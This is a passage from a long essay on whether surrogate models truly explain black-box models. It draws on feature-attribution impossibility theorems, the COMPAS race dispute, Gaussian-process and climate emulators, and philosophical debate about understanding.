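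They then shifted one feature at a time to see whether the models behaved as the explanations implied. When SHAP ranked different features first for two models, each model should have been more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model was. This was not the case in 76% of the applicable comparisons for houses and 66% for wines, so most of the apparent differences seem to have come from SHAP rather than the models. Low rankings were also unreliable, since between 26% and 33% of the features that the methods rated as nearly irrelevant still changed the prediction or the explanation by more than the set tolerance.

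### The impossibility theorems

For SHAP and some related methods, there is a proof that the explanation can leave basic questions about the black box open. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider methods with two properties:

- A method is *complete* if its values for all the features add up to the black box's output for the case minus its average output over a baseline, which is a set of reference cases or a single one.
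- A method is *linear* if, whenever the black box is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the value it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the black box's slopes along a straight path from a reference case to the case in question. The theorems do not cover LIME.

An example with one feature shows the problem. Take the applicant on £30,000 and a reference applicant with no income. Completeness then forces the value for income to be f(30) − f(0), with income in thousands of pounds. Here are three possible lending models:

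| Lending model | f(0) | f(30) | Value for income | Slope at £30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by 3 points per £1,000 throughout | 300 | 390 | +90 | +3 |
| Rises to 420 at £20,000, then falls by 3 per £1,000 | 300 | 390 | +90 | −3 |
| Falls to 330 at £10,000, then rises by 3 per £1,000 | 390 | 390 | 0 | +3 |

The first two models give income the same value, but a raise would help the applicant under one and hurt them under the other. Under the third, income has a value of zero, even though the score depends on income. The value compares the applicant with someone very different, but the applicant wants to know what a small change would do.

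The general result rests on two assumptions. First, the feature can vary beyond the neighbourhood the user cares about, and the baseline includes some cases outside that neighbourhood. Second, for any behaviour inside the neighbourhood, the class of possible black boxes includes a model that behaves that way there and consists of a few straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition, but linear models do not.

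Under these assumptions, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the case and any number, the class contains a model that behaves that way there and gives the feature that number. The proof extends the method in the table. They keep the model's behaviour near the case fixed and adjust the model elsewhere until the baseline average produces the number they want.

The main theorem follows. Suppose a user wants to decide between two hypotheses about the black box, such as "raising income helps" and "raising income hurts", and uses only the attribution. Let *sensitivity* be the chance of detecting the second hypothesis when it is true, and *specificity* the chance of keeping the first when that is true, each for the least favourable model. Then for every possible decision rule

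specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both, which meets this limit exactly, so no rule based on the attribution can guarantee better results than guessing.

This claim is about the worst case, and networks trained on real data may be nothing like it. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that even for simple curves of the form axⁿ − x, with *a* drawn at random from a normal distribution, the attribution at x = 1 has the opposite sign to the slope at least a quarter of the time for a range of baselines. They also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, some of tables and some of images, with ten neural networks for each. The tasks were to tell whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing. LIME and plain gradients sometimes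 did better on the simple tables, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

People do use the methods this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took SHAP values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's estimate of patient survival. The theorem implies that a value near zero does not establish this without further assumptions.

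There are several ways around the theorems. For very small changes, the slope at the case is a reliable guide. Assumptions that narrow the class of black boxes also help. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what the question is and querying the black box about it many times. For our applicant, that means entering £31,000, £32,000 and so on into the form.

### Race and the COMPAS scores

In the best-known dispute about what a fitted model shows, outsiders could not run such queries. The dispute concerned COMPAS, a commercial system used in American criminal cases to rate defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Its owner, Northpointe (now Equivant), kept the formula secret. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and matched them to criminal records.

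In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica fitted a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability, to predict whether COMPAS had rated a defendant medium or high rather than low. The inputs were race, sex, age band (under 25, 25 to 45 or over 45), the number of prior offences, whether the charge was a misdemeanour, and whether the person reoffended within two years. The regression was a surrogate because it imitated COMPAS's outputs, although ProPublica did not call it one.

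In the model fitted to 6,172 defendants, being Black had a weight of 0.477. ProPublica reported that, with the other factors held constant, Black defendants were 45% more likely than white ones to get a higher score, and 77% more likely on the separate score for violent crime. The 45% figure applies to men aged 25 to 45 who had no prior offences, faced a felony charge and did not reoffend. The weights imply that such a man had a 17.9% chance of a medium or high score if he was white and a 25.9% chance if he was Black. With five prior offences, the chances rise to 45% and 57%, a relative difference of only 26%.

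In its main news story, ProPublica described the regression as a test that had "isolated the effect of race" from criminal history, reoffending, age and gender. Many readers took this to mean that COMPAS itself treated Black defendants more harshly.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, argued that the regression could not support that conclusion. They first tested the formula for the violence score in Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which gave age a constant weight. If the formula were right, the lowest scores at each age, which mostly belonged to people with no criminal record, would form a straight line when plotted against age, but they formed a curve. Before conversion to the scale of 1 to 10, the general score fell by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, by 0.033 a year until about 50, and by 0.021 a year after that.

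ProPublica's three age bands fit such a curve badly. Rudin and colleagues estimate that age alone lowers the score by about 0.87 between 25 and 45, but ProPublica's regression treated everyone in that band alike. Black defendants in the data also tended to be younger than white ones, as Rudin, Wang and Coker note in their 2018 preprint of the same paper. The weight on race could therefore have included part of the effect of age.

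Their second objection would apply even if ProPublica had handled age perfectly. An accurate model of COMPAS that uses race does not prove that COMPAS uses race, because there may be an equally accurate model that doesn't. To show this, Rudin and colleagues subtracted their age curve from the scores and predicted the remainder using four methods, with and without race as an input. The table gives the typical error (RMSE) for the general score.

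| Method | Without race | With race |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.573 | 0.562 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 |
| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.506 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 |

Researchers who studied COMPAS hypothesised that it depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* also examined COMPAS, by looking among the models that approximated it well for those that relied most and least on race.

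The second objection is sound, but by the same reasoning an accurate model without race does not prove that COMPAS is independent of race. The small differences in the table don't settle the question either, because a difference between groups may barely change the overall error. About half the defendants in ProPublica's sample were Black. In a linear model, dropping a yes-or-no feature that splits the cases in half and is unrelated to the other features raises the mean squared error by a quarter of the square of its weight. By this rough calculation, the rise from 0.562 to 0.573 corresponds to a weight of about 0.22, which is as much difference as four years of age makes for someone under 33.

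Such a difference would still not show that COMPAS uses race. Its questionnaire has up to 137 items, and Rudin and colleagues had none of the items on work and education or on substance abuse. Suppose a score adds one point for unemployment and ignores race, and that 40% of Black defendants and 20% of white ones are unemployed. A surrogate that includes race but not employment will give race a weight of 0.2. That weight correctly measures the difference in average scores, but the difference comes from unemployment. Rudin and colleagues criticise other attempts to reconstruct COMPAS for this problem. They designed their estimate of the age curve to avoid it, but their comparison of models with and without race does not avoid it. They acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could verify their hypotheses.

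Northpointe had objected to the regression from the start, and Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* lists misspecified regression models among several errors that it says led to a false conclusion of racial bias. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder in a journal of the US federal courts, likewise concluded that ProPublica had failed to show that COMPAS itself was biased. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered that the reporters had only been trying to identify a possible relationship between race and high scores, and that Black defendants tended to get higher scores than white defendants with similar characteristics. This is a more modest claim than having isolated the effect of race. A regression on recorded scores can support a claim of this kind if the characteristics are measured finely enough, but three age bands were probably too coarse.

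Northpointe also replied to the 2020 paper, and Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) answered its main points in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*. The company said that the formula in its guide was informal and never meant as a technical description. Rudin and colleagues took this as a sign that COMPAS transforms age non-linearly, as they had conjectured. Northpointe also objected that Rudin and colleagues' models "without age" still included age at first arrest, which is closely related to age. Rudin and colleagues replied that they had looked for a dependence on that variable and found none.

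Northpointe's third point, that COMPAS counts arrests rather than charges, had more effect. Rudin and colleagues had counted charges and found that the scores depended surprisingly little on criminal history. When they redid the plots with arrests, the relationship was somewhat clearer, and they acknowledged that cleaner data might reveal COMPAS's dependence on criminal history. Their reconstruction was therefore sensitive to how they measured one of its inputs.

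ProPublica's other main finding does not depend on a surrogate. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. These figures compare COMPAS's outputs directly with what happened, so objections to the regression do not affect them. Whether they amount to unfairness is a separate dispute. Rudin and colleagues point out that a model using only age does as badly by the same measure.

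To find out what COMPAS uses, investigators would need its full list of inputs and permission to run questionnaires with one answer changed at a time.

### What further evidence each conclusion needs

The table assumes a surrogate with high fidelity on a random sample of ordinary applications.

| Conclusion about the lending model | Does the fidelity score support it? | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
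| Its overall approval rate is close to the surrogate's | Yes, to within the rate of disagreement plus sampling error | None for the same population |
| It approves one group more often than another | Only if the surrogate's gap is larger than the possible error | Fidelity measured separately in each group |
| It would refuse this particular applicant | Only as a probability | One query |
| It matches the surrogate on unusual applications | No | Queries of that kind, or a guarantee about how the outputs vary |
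| Its output depends on a given input | No | Queries that change only that input |
| A higher income would help this applicant | No | Queries at the higher incomes |
| It uses neither race nor a stand-in for race | No | The full list of inputs, and tests of each one that is correlated with race |
| It reaches its outputs by the surrogate's steps | No | Access to its internal workings |
| The patterns it relies on are true of borrowers | No | Data on who repaid |

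## Emulators of scientific simulations

Emulators are surrogates for slow simulations, and statisticians have built them since the 1980s. An emulator normally comes with an error margin for each prediction, whereas a fidelity score is a single number for a whole set of inputs. The methods used to build emulators are a useful standard for the surrogates that explain machine-learning models.

### Why a slow simulation needs an emulator

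*Bayesian Analysis of Computer Code Outputs* (O'Hagan 2004) describes an invented problem in which a simulation has 15 uncertain inputs and its users want to know which matter most. A standard sampling method would have needed 15,360 runs, but an emulator fitted to 250 runs gave the same accuracy. If each run took an hour, the emulator would cut the computing time from 640 days to about ten.

An emulator saves simulation runs by relying on smoothness. If small changes in the inputs make only small changes to the output, each run also provides information about the output at nearby inputs. Simple random sampling does not use this information.

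O'Hagan sets two requirements for an emulator. At an input where the simulation has already been run, the emulator should return the known output with no uncertainty. Everywhere else, it should give a plausible estimate and a realistic margin of error. An ordinary regression line fails the first requirement because it misses most of the known outputs. In O'Hagan's experience, neural networks typically fail the second because they understate the uncertainty between the inputs already run.

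### A Gaussian process fitted to three runs

The usual emulator is a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over whole functions in which the output at each input has a normal distribution. O'Hagan illustrates it with the function

f(x) = x + 3 sin(x/2)

and pretends that it is slow to compute. The settings below are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not O'Hagan's.

The modeller first chooses the runs, which should be well spread over the range of interest. With one input, for example, runs at x = 1, 3.5 and 6 give outputs of 2.44, 6.45 and 6.42. With several inputs, a common choice is a Latin hypercube, which cuts each input's range into as many slices as there are runs and puts one run in each slice. O'Hagan suggests generating 100 of these at random and keeping the one whose closest two points are furthest apart.

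Next comes the prior, which states what we expect before seeing any output. Let every output have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3, and let the outputs at x and x′ have the correlation

r(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

The length scale ℓ sets how smooth we expect the function to be. With ℓ = 2.5, the correlation between outputs is 0.92 for inputs one unit apart and 0.14 for inputs five units apart.

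To predict the output at a new input x, we give each run xᵢ a weight wᵢ. The weights are the solution of three linear equations, one for each run:

Σⱼ r(xᵢ, xⱼ) wⱼ = r(x, xᵢ)

The prediction and its variance are then

- mean = 5 + Σ wᵢ (yᵢ − 5)
- variance = 9 × (1 − Σ wᵢ r(x, xᵢ))

where yᵢ is the output of run i. The general formula also has a term for noise in the data, which Chkrebtii (2018), in *Computer experiments and discrepancy*, sets to zero for computer experiments. At x = 2 the weights are 0.61, 0.55 and −0.14, so the prediction is

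5 + 0.61 × (−2.56) + 0.55 × 1.45 − 0.14 × 1.42 = 4.04

with a standard deviation of 0.40. The table gives margins of two standard deviations, which should contain the true output about 95% of the time.

| Input | Prediction | Margin | True output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.04 | ±0.79 | 4.52 |
| 3.5 (one of the runs) | 6.45 | 0 | 6.45 |
| 5 | 7.02 | ±0.79 | 6.80 |
| 8 | 5.08 | ±3.56 | 5.73 |
| 12 | 4.94 | ±5.98 | 11.16 |

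The margin is zero at the runs, modest between them and wide beyond them. Far from any run, the emulator's prediction depends only on its prior. At x = 12 the true output falls outside even the wide margin, because the prior did not include the function's upward trend. Modellers often reduce this problem by fitting a straight line first and then modelling the residuals with the Gaussian process.

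To validate the emulator, the modeller runs the simulation at new inputs and checks whether the outputs fall within the margins. The outputs at 2 and 5 do. Suppose we had assumed a smoother function, with ℓ = 5. The predictions at 2 and 5 become 4.38 and 6.96, both closer to the true outputs, but the margins shrink to ±0.11 and both outputs fall outside them. A modeller who compared only the sizes of the errors would prefer this second emulator, although its margins are far too narrow. In practice the modeller estimates ℓ from the runs, and two new runs would be too few to check that estimate properly.

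Emulators are especially efficient for estimating averages. O'Hagan let the input x vary randomly around 3.5 with a standard deviation of 1.2, which makes the true average output 5.966. An emulator built from three runs estimated it as 5.958, with a standard deviation of 0.051. Random sampling would need about 500 runs to be as precise.

### The simulation's error about the world

These margins concern only the gap between the emulator and the simulation. The simulation may itself be wrong about the world, and Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian calibration of computer models*, introduced the standard way to keep the two errors apart. They write

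measurement at x = f(x, u) + b(x) + measurement error

where *u* stands for the best values of the simulation's adjustable settings. The *discrepancy* b(x) is the error that remains even with those settings, and it gets a Gaussian process of its own.

Suppose a simulation of a body falling through air ignores air resistance and computes the speed as gt. An emulator can reproduce this straight line exactly after two runs of the simulation. After five seconds the simulation gives 49 metres per second, but the real body falls at 38.6, so the discrepancy is −10.4. Only measurements can reveal this, not more runs of the simulation. *Analyzing Stochastic Computer Models* (2020) describes a similar failure in an epidemic simulation, which continued to predict infections after the real epidemic had died out. Analysts found the fault by comparing the simulation with field data up to week 42.

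The discrepancy is easy to confuse with a badly chosen setting. If *g* is adjustable, setting it to 7.7 makes the simulation match the measured speed at five seconds with no discrepancy. Leaving it at 9.8 and adding a discrepancy of −10.4 fits equally well. For any value of *g*, some discrepancy function fits every measurement. Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, note that the method can give unreasonable values for the settings but is more robust when it predicts the physical outcome.

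Outside knowledge can separate the two. Air resistance is negligible at the very start of a fall, so early measurements should give a nearly correct value of *g*. The review *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) lists a more general remedy, calibrating against several outputs or operating conditions at once.

Kennedy and O'Hagan fitted the emulator and the discrepancy together, using both simulation runs and measurements. According to the textbook chapter *Calibration and Sensitivity* (Chapter 8), later statisticians found that the measurements can then make the emulator depart from the simulation it is supposed to copy, and they recommended fitting the emulator to the runs alone. The emulator should reproduce the simulation's errors, just as the lending model's surrogate should reproduce that model's mistakes. If the emulator silently corrects the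 simulation, nobody can tell how wrong the simulation was.

### Climate emulators in the IPCC's sixth assessment

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, depends on emulators to assess large numbers of emissions scenarios quickly. For the 2022 volume of its sixth assessment, on cutting emissions, it had to estimate the warming from 1,202 scenarios. Kikstra, Nicholls and colleagues (2022), in *The IPCC Sixth Assessment Report WGIII climate assessment of mitigation pathways*, report that there were only three weeks between the cut-off date for published scenarios and the deadline for the final draft. The most detailed climate models could not have run all the scenarios in that time.

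The IPCC used small physical models instead of Gaussian processes. The temperature part of one of them, FaIR, divides the climate into two layers:

- C dT/dt = F + λT − εγ(T − T₀)
- C₀ dT₀/dt = γ(T − T₀)

*T* is the warming of the surface layer and T₀ that of the deep ocean, and *C* and C₀ are the heat needed to warm each layer by one degree. *F* is the extra heating from greenhouse gases and other causes. The negative number λ measures how much more heat the planet loses as it warms. γ measures how quickly heat passes into the deep ocean, and ε adjusts for changes in the planet's heat loss while the ocean is still warming. When both layers have stopped warming, T = −F/λ. A doubling of carbon dioxide adds about 3.71 watts per square metre, so with λ = −1.24 the surface would eventually warm by 3°C.

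*Evaluating Physical Climate Model Emulators for Global Warming Projections* (Nayak, Armour and Battisti, 2025) describes how the IPCC's scientists calibrated FaIR. They drew many sets of parameters from plausible ranges, then kept those whose results agreed with observed warming, ocean heat uptake and atmospheric carbon dioxide. The IPCC's emulators were therefore not pure surrogates, because they had to match both observations and the complex models' projections for standard scenarios.

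In its volume on emissions, the IPCC used only global results from emulators, so it did not assess regional effects, such as those of local air pollution. For the main warming projections in its volume on physical science, it averaged the emulators' ranges with those from complex models that it had constrained with observations.

The choice of emulator still mattered a great deal. The most ambitious class of scenarios keeps warming to 1.5°C with more than 50% probability and little or no overshoot. Kikstra and colleagues report that this class contains 97 scenarios with MAGICC as the emulator and 203 with FaIR. A third emulator, CICERO-SCM, used only as a sensitivity check, would have put 521 there. Many scenarios in this class peak between 1.5 and 1.6°C, so a tenth-of-a-degree difference between emulators can move a scenario in or out.

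Two tests have since compared the two-layer equations with complex climate models. Jackson, Maycock and Andrews (2022), in *Errors in simple climate model emulations*, fitted the equations mostly to an artificial experiment in which carbon dioxide suddenly quadruples. When they applied the fitted equations to a mid-range emissions scenario, some errors were above 0.5°C. For two of the complex models, the emulator's errors about greenhouse gases and about aerosols (fine particles that mostly cool the climate) partly cancelled over the historical period, which made the emulator look more accurate than it was.

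Nayak and colleagues followed the IPCC's method more closely. They treated each of four complex models in turn as if it were the real world, kept the versions of the emulator that matched its warming and ocean heat uptake around 2000–2020, and compared their projections for 2080–2100 with the model's own. On average, the emulator was close for three models and about 0.4°C too low for the fourth. Some of the close matches depended on offsetting errors in heat loss and ocean heat uptake.

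The same problem arose with the gas at 1,026 K, where two omitted forces nearly cancelled. A match on past temperatures is therefore weak evidence that an emulator has the heat flows right, and errors that cancel today may stop cancelling when the mix of gases and aerosols changes. Both papers call for tests on data that were not used in the fitting. A modeller can test an emulator this way against a complex climate model by running that model to 2100, but nobody can yet run the same test against the real climate.

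### Explaining a simulation through its emulator

Engineers increasingly explain simulations by applying SHAP and similar methods to their emulators. One explanation may need thousands of evaluations, which an emulator can run much faster than the simulation. But the explanation can then reflect features that only the emulator has. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* warns that an emulator adds its own layer of assumptions and uncertainty between the inputs and the physics.

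In O'Hagan's toy example, the emulator built from three runs estimates the average output almost perfectly, but its curve rises between x = 5 and x = 7, where the true function falls. An engineer using the emulator to decide whether to raise x in that range would have chosen wrongly. Two more runs, at x = 5 and x = 7, would have exposed the error, because the true output drops from 6.80 to 5.95.

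Simulations with random events are harder to explain. Such a simulation gives different outputs when run twice with the same inputs, and an emulator that passes through every point turns this noise into bumps. SHAP then divides the bumps among the inputs as if they were real effects. Saves and colleagues therefore check an emulator's error margins before they explain it. For each held-out run, they divide the squared error by the variance that the emulator predicted. They then average the results and take the absolute value of the average's logarithm. A value near zero means the margins are about right. In the three-run example, the emulator with ℓ = 2.5 scores 0.12 on the two test points and the one with ℓ = 5 scores 1.96.

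Saves and colleagues applied their workflow to a deterministic simulation of a hybrid-electric aircraft and a stochastic simulation of urban segregation. They also compared the emulators' explanations with the original simulation, which can expose an artefact that several emulators share.

A Gaussian process allows another check. O'Hagan draws random functions from the fitted distribution, all of which match the simulator's output at the existing runs. An engineer could explain each function separately. If raising x helps in half of them and hurts in the other half, the runs do not yet show which it does. This check works only if the distribution's uncertainty margins are accurate.

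### Whether a surrogate is always worse than its source

*Axioms for Model Fidelity Evaluation* gives two reasons for its axiom that a surrogate has strictly less fidelity than its source: the surrogate loses the original's physics, and it learns only from a finite sample of inputs and outputs, so it makes errors between the sampled points.

Whether the axiom is true depends on what fidelity means. The paper treats it as the amount of information a model carries about the real system. On this view, a model that predicts coin tosses correctly 20% of the time has more fidelity than one that is right 50% of the time, because someone who knows the first model's record can bet against it and win 80% of the time. The paper also holds that nobody can compare a model with reality directly, only with a *referent*, the best available knowledge of the system.

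The paper tests how steep a slope a simulated vehicle can climb, and the referent is the same tyre model that the surrogate copies. That model scores 1.000 because the test compares it with itself, and the surrogate, a random forest, scores 0.380. No surrogate could score higher than its source in this test. A tie is possible, however, so "strictly less" should be "no more". The score depends only on the average and spread of the outputs, and a surrogate could match both. A simulation whose output is a straight line can even be copied exactly from two runs.

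When compared with measurements of the world, a surrogate can be more accurate than the simulation it approximates. Suppose the true value is 20, and runs of a noisy simulation scatter around 22 with a standard deviation of 3. The typical error of one run is √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6. A smooth emulator that in effect averages 25 neighbouring runs cuts the scatter to 0.6, so its typical error is √(2² + 0.6²), or about 2.1. The smoothing reduces the noise but not the simulation's bias of 2.

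O'Hagan makes a similar remark about simulations that contain artificial jumps, for instance where the program switches from one equation to another. An emulator smooths out these jumps, so it copies the simulation less accurately but may describe reality better, if reality is smoother.

A defender of the axiom could reply that the simulation's users could average 25 runs themselves and do about as well. That is right, and the axiom is sound insofar as processing a simulation's outputs cannot add information about the world. But the assumption that the world is smooth does add information, and so do measurements. Nayak and colleagues note that the latest complex models warm more on average than observations suggest they should, while modellers can adjust an emulator to agree with the observations. Such an emulator may well be closer to the truth than many of the complex models, but it is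 based on observations as well as the models' outputs.

Smoothing is harmful if the randomness is real. Epidemics vary by chance, and an emulator that returned only the average would not show how bad one could get. The random forest in the vehicle test scored lower for this reason. Its average differed from the tyre model's by only 0.014%, but its outputs had less than half the spread.

Some reports of surrogates that beat simulations do not conflict with the axiom, because they make a different comparison. In *ASURA-FDPS-ML* (2024), for example, a surrogate for the effects of exploding stars came closer to a high-resolution simulation than a low-resolution simulation did.

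### Domain, error margins and reruns

A well-made emulator has a stated domain, the range of inputs that its runs cover. Surrogates that explain machine-learning models seldom have one. LIME fits each explanation to a neighbourhood around one case, but a refused applicant who receives a list of weights is not normally told how far from that case they apply. The weights also usually lack an error margin for the applicant's own case and come, at best, with a fidelity score for the whole neighbourhood.

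Emulator builders can also run the simulation itself when a prediction matters. The bank's staff can do this more easily than most emulator builders, because the lending model runs in a fraction of a second. An applicant or a regulator usually cannot run it.

The staff could borrow all three practices. They might fit an emulator to the lending model's score for incomes between £20,000 and £60,000, where the score has no sharp bends, and apply the 400-point threshold afterwards. Emulating the decision itself would work badly, because a Gaussian process would blur the jump from "refuse" to "approve" at the threshold. If the emulator predicts 370 ± 6 points for an applicant, the staff can expect a refusal. If it predicts 396 ± 6, they should run the application through the lending model. The margin applies only to the score, not to the reasons for it. A Gaussian process is also no easier to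 interpret than many black boxes, so the staff would still need a simpler surrogate to show to the applicant.

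## Whether surrogates explain or merely rationalise

Suppose a bank fits a simple surrogate to its lending model, finds that the surrogate's fidelity is high, and tells a rejected applicant, "Your income was too low." The bank has explained the decision if the model refused the application because of the income. Otherwise it has only rationalised the decision, like a manager who thinks up a respectable reason for a decision after making it. Some critics say that surrogates only ever rationalise.

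### The rationalisation objection

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explanations of a black box "must be wrong", because if a surrogate matched the black box perfectly, people would no longer need the black box. Rudin adds that a surrogate with 90% agreement is wrong 10% of the time. People who cannot tell which explanations are wrong cannot trust the explanations, and so cannot trust the black box either.

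This last argument is weaker than it looks, because the staff can easily catch wrong outputs by running an application through both models and comparing the results. But agreement does not show whether the surrogate reached the right output for the wrong reason, which may happen in far more or far fewer than 10% of cases. Rudin considers such errors the more important problem. For example, a surrogate might report that a defendant is likely to be arrested again because he is Black, when the black box uses only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Rudin therefore suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

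Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, call explanations from surrogates "fool's gold". A surrogate's reasons need not be the black box's actual reasons, so people get only "ersatz understanding", the false impression that they understand the black box better. They argue mainly against regulators requiring medical devices to come with explanations. They make an exception for researchers who use many approximations of a black box to generate hypotheses, which they then test.

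The critics disagree about what to do instead. Rudin wants all high-stakes decisions to use models that people can read directly, and points out that three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. Babic and colleagues accept a black box where accuracy matters most, such as in detecting irregular heartbeats, and want regulators to rely more on clinical trials. But they want a readable model used to decide who gets a scarce dialysis machine, even if it is somewhat less accurate, because patients are owed a fair procedure. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, take up the objection again for criminal justice, health care and finance.

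Fleisher restates the objection as an argument:

1. A surrogate does not compute the same function as the black box.
2. A surrogate matches the black box's outputs imperfectly.
3. If both of these are true of a surrogate, it probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.
4. Therefore surrogates do not provide a significant degree of understanding.

This conclusion, that the understanding is too slight to be useful, is milder than the critics' own, so the argument is easier to defend. Fleisher accepts the first two premises and rejects the third.

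The second premise is false of some surrogates. With an applicant's other details fixed, a straight line can match the lending model's score exactly at every income below £60,000, and Fleisher himself accepts that a LIME surrogate may be perfectly faithful near one case. But a perfect match would not satisfy the critics, because a surrogate can match every output and still give the wrong reason for it.

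### An earlier comparison with scientific models

In *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter compared surrogates to scientific models before Fleisher did. Their example is Newtonian physics, which is accurate enough for most engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. Engineers know roughly where it fails, but a refused loan applicant who receives a surrogate usually has no idea where the surrogate fails, and may take it as a description of how the whole lending model works.

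They borrow a classification of a model's properties from the philosopher Mary Hesse. A property is a *positive analogy* if we know that the target shares it, a *negative analogy* if we know that it doesn't, and a *neutral analogy* if we don't know. In the linear surrogate fitted near £30,000, the slope of 3 points per £1,000 is a positive analogy, because the staff have checked it on the lending model. The surrogate's lack of a ceiling is a negative analogy. If the surrogate also gives debts a weight that nobody has tested, that weight is a neutral analogy. Mittelstadt and colleagues complain that developers of explanation methods seldom test their approximations or work out where they apply, which leaves most of a surrogate's properties neutral.

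They conclude that surrogates are useful to experts as a do-it-yourself kit for answering "what if" questions. For the people a decision affects, they prefer *counterfactual explanations*, which describe a similar case that would have had a different outcome. Our applicant scores 390 points on an income of £30,000 and needs 400, so the bank could say, "With an income of £33,400, we would have approved you." The staff can confirm this with a single query, and nobody has to interpret a second model. However, the explanation isn't useful to an applicant who cannot earn more.

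Fleisher reads Mittelstadt and colleagues as drawing the opposite conclusion from the same comparison, that surrogates' resemblance to scientific models is a reason to doubt that they give understanding. But their position is closer to his than he suggests, because they say local approximations can explain reliably if recipients understand the limits. The disagreement is mostly about how often recipients understand them.

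### Fleisher's defence

Fleisher's reply starts from an account of understanding based mainly on Potochnik's. On this account, a person understands why something happened if they grasp an explanation of it. The explanation consists of information about the relevant causal patterns, and to grasp it, the person must accept it and be able to use that information. Fleisher leaves open whether there are other ways to understand something.

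He takes his definition of cause from the philosopher James Woodward. One factor causes another if changing the first, while holding the rest fixed, changes the second across a variety of circumstances. By this standard, income is a cause of the lending model's score for applicants earning around £30,000. An applicant who learns that each extra £1,000 adds about 3 points, and who can work out how large a raise would be enough, has some understanding of the refusal. Understanding comes in degrees, and an engineer who knew what every weight in the model did would understand more. Similarly, a layperson who learns that heat and drought are making wildfires more frequent understands something, though less than a climate scientist.

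A false model can therefore give understanding if it contains correct information about a causal pattern. This is widely accepted for the ideal gas law. Fleisher argues that surrogates are similar, because their distortions serve the same three functions as idealisations in science.

Some systems have too many causes for anyone to follow a complete model of them. LIME replaces a neural network with a weighted sum that a person could work out on paper, and presents the result as a bar chart or a picture with the unimportant parts greyed out. Fleisher concedes that such simplification is weak evidence by itself, since anyone can easily invent a simple model that is false.

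An idealisation can flag a factor as unimportant by giving it an obviously false value, as when physicists set the forces between gas molecules to zero. Similarly, when LIME greys out everything in a picture except the cat's face, it indicates that the rest made no important difference to the label "cat".

This comparison is less convincing than Fleisher suggests. The physicists' readers know that molecules attract each other, so they recognise the zero as a signal. A reader of a LIME explanation doesn't know what the black box uses and may take a zero literally. The zero may also come from LIME's limit on the number of features. Suppose a missed payment lowered our applicant's score by 12 points, and the staff told LIME to use only two features. If income and debts have larger effects, the missed payment gets no weight, even though the applicant would have scored 402 and got the loan without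 it.

Some idealisations focus on one pattern by leaving out factors that do matter. Vampire bats sometimes regurgitate blood for other bats that have failed to find food that night. Biologists use a repeated game, in which sharing pays off in the long run, to explain how this behaviour could evolve. The model assumes that the bats interact in pairs, reproduce asexually and belong to an infinite population. Limited resources and the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction affect real bats, but including them would make the long-term benefit of sharing harder to see. According to Fleisher, LIME likewise ignores what would happen if a feature changed drastically. This suits loan applicants, who can act on small changes more easily than large ones.

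But LIME is not always as local as this defence requires. On text and images, it removes whole words or patches, which is not a small change. Shrestha and colleagues also found that its default neighbourhood was too wide to count as local on the tabular datasets they tested.

### How much the three signs establish

The example of correlated features is a hard test for this defence. The black box scored people only by the length of their credit history and the surrogate only by their age, but these features were so closely correlated that the surrogate's R² was 0.99. The surrogate is as simple as a model can be, flags credit history as unimportant and focuses on a single pattern, so it shows all three signs even though it is wrong about the only feature the black box uses.

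Fleisher treats the three signs as fallible evidence that counts only alongside the usual marks of a good model, such as accurate predictions. That requirement does not rule out this surrogate, which also predicts very well. His definition of understanding does rule it out, because the surrogate contains no information about a causal pattern from age to score. Changing someone's age alone would leave the black box's score unchanged, so people who accept the surrogate do not understand the black box, however well the surrogate fits it.

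A surrogate therefore explains an output if the black box responds to changes in its inputs as the surrogate predicts, and otherwise only rationalises it. The staff can test this by changing one input at a time, but they cannot infer it from the surrogate's simplicity or fidelity.

Fleisher argues only that no objection of principle rules out understanding through surrogates, and he grants that successful uses may be rare at present. If they are rare, the third premise could still be true of today's methods, because the premise is only that such a surrogate *probably* gives no significant understanding. The critics would then be right to distrust an unchecked explanation but wrong to say that no surrogate can explain.

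### Whether anyone knows what a surrogate leaves out

Fleisher considers a remaining worry that, because we use a surrogate when we do not understand the black box, we may have no way to be sure that what we learn from the surrogate about the black box is true. He answers that scientists are in the same position with bat evolution and climate change, which they can access only through models. They trust those models because the models predict well, explain a lot and fit with other theories.

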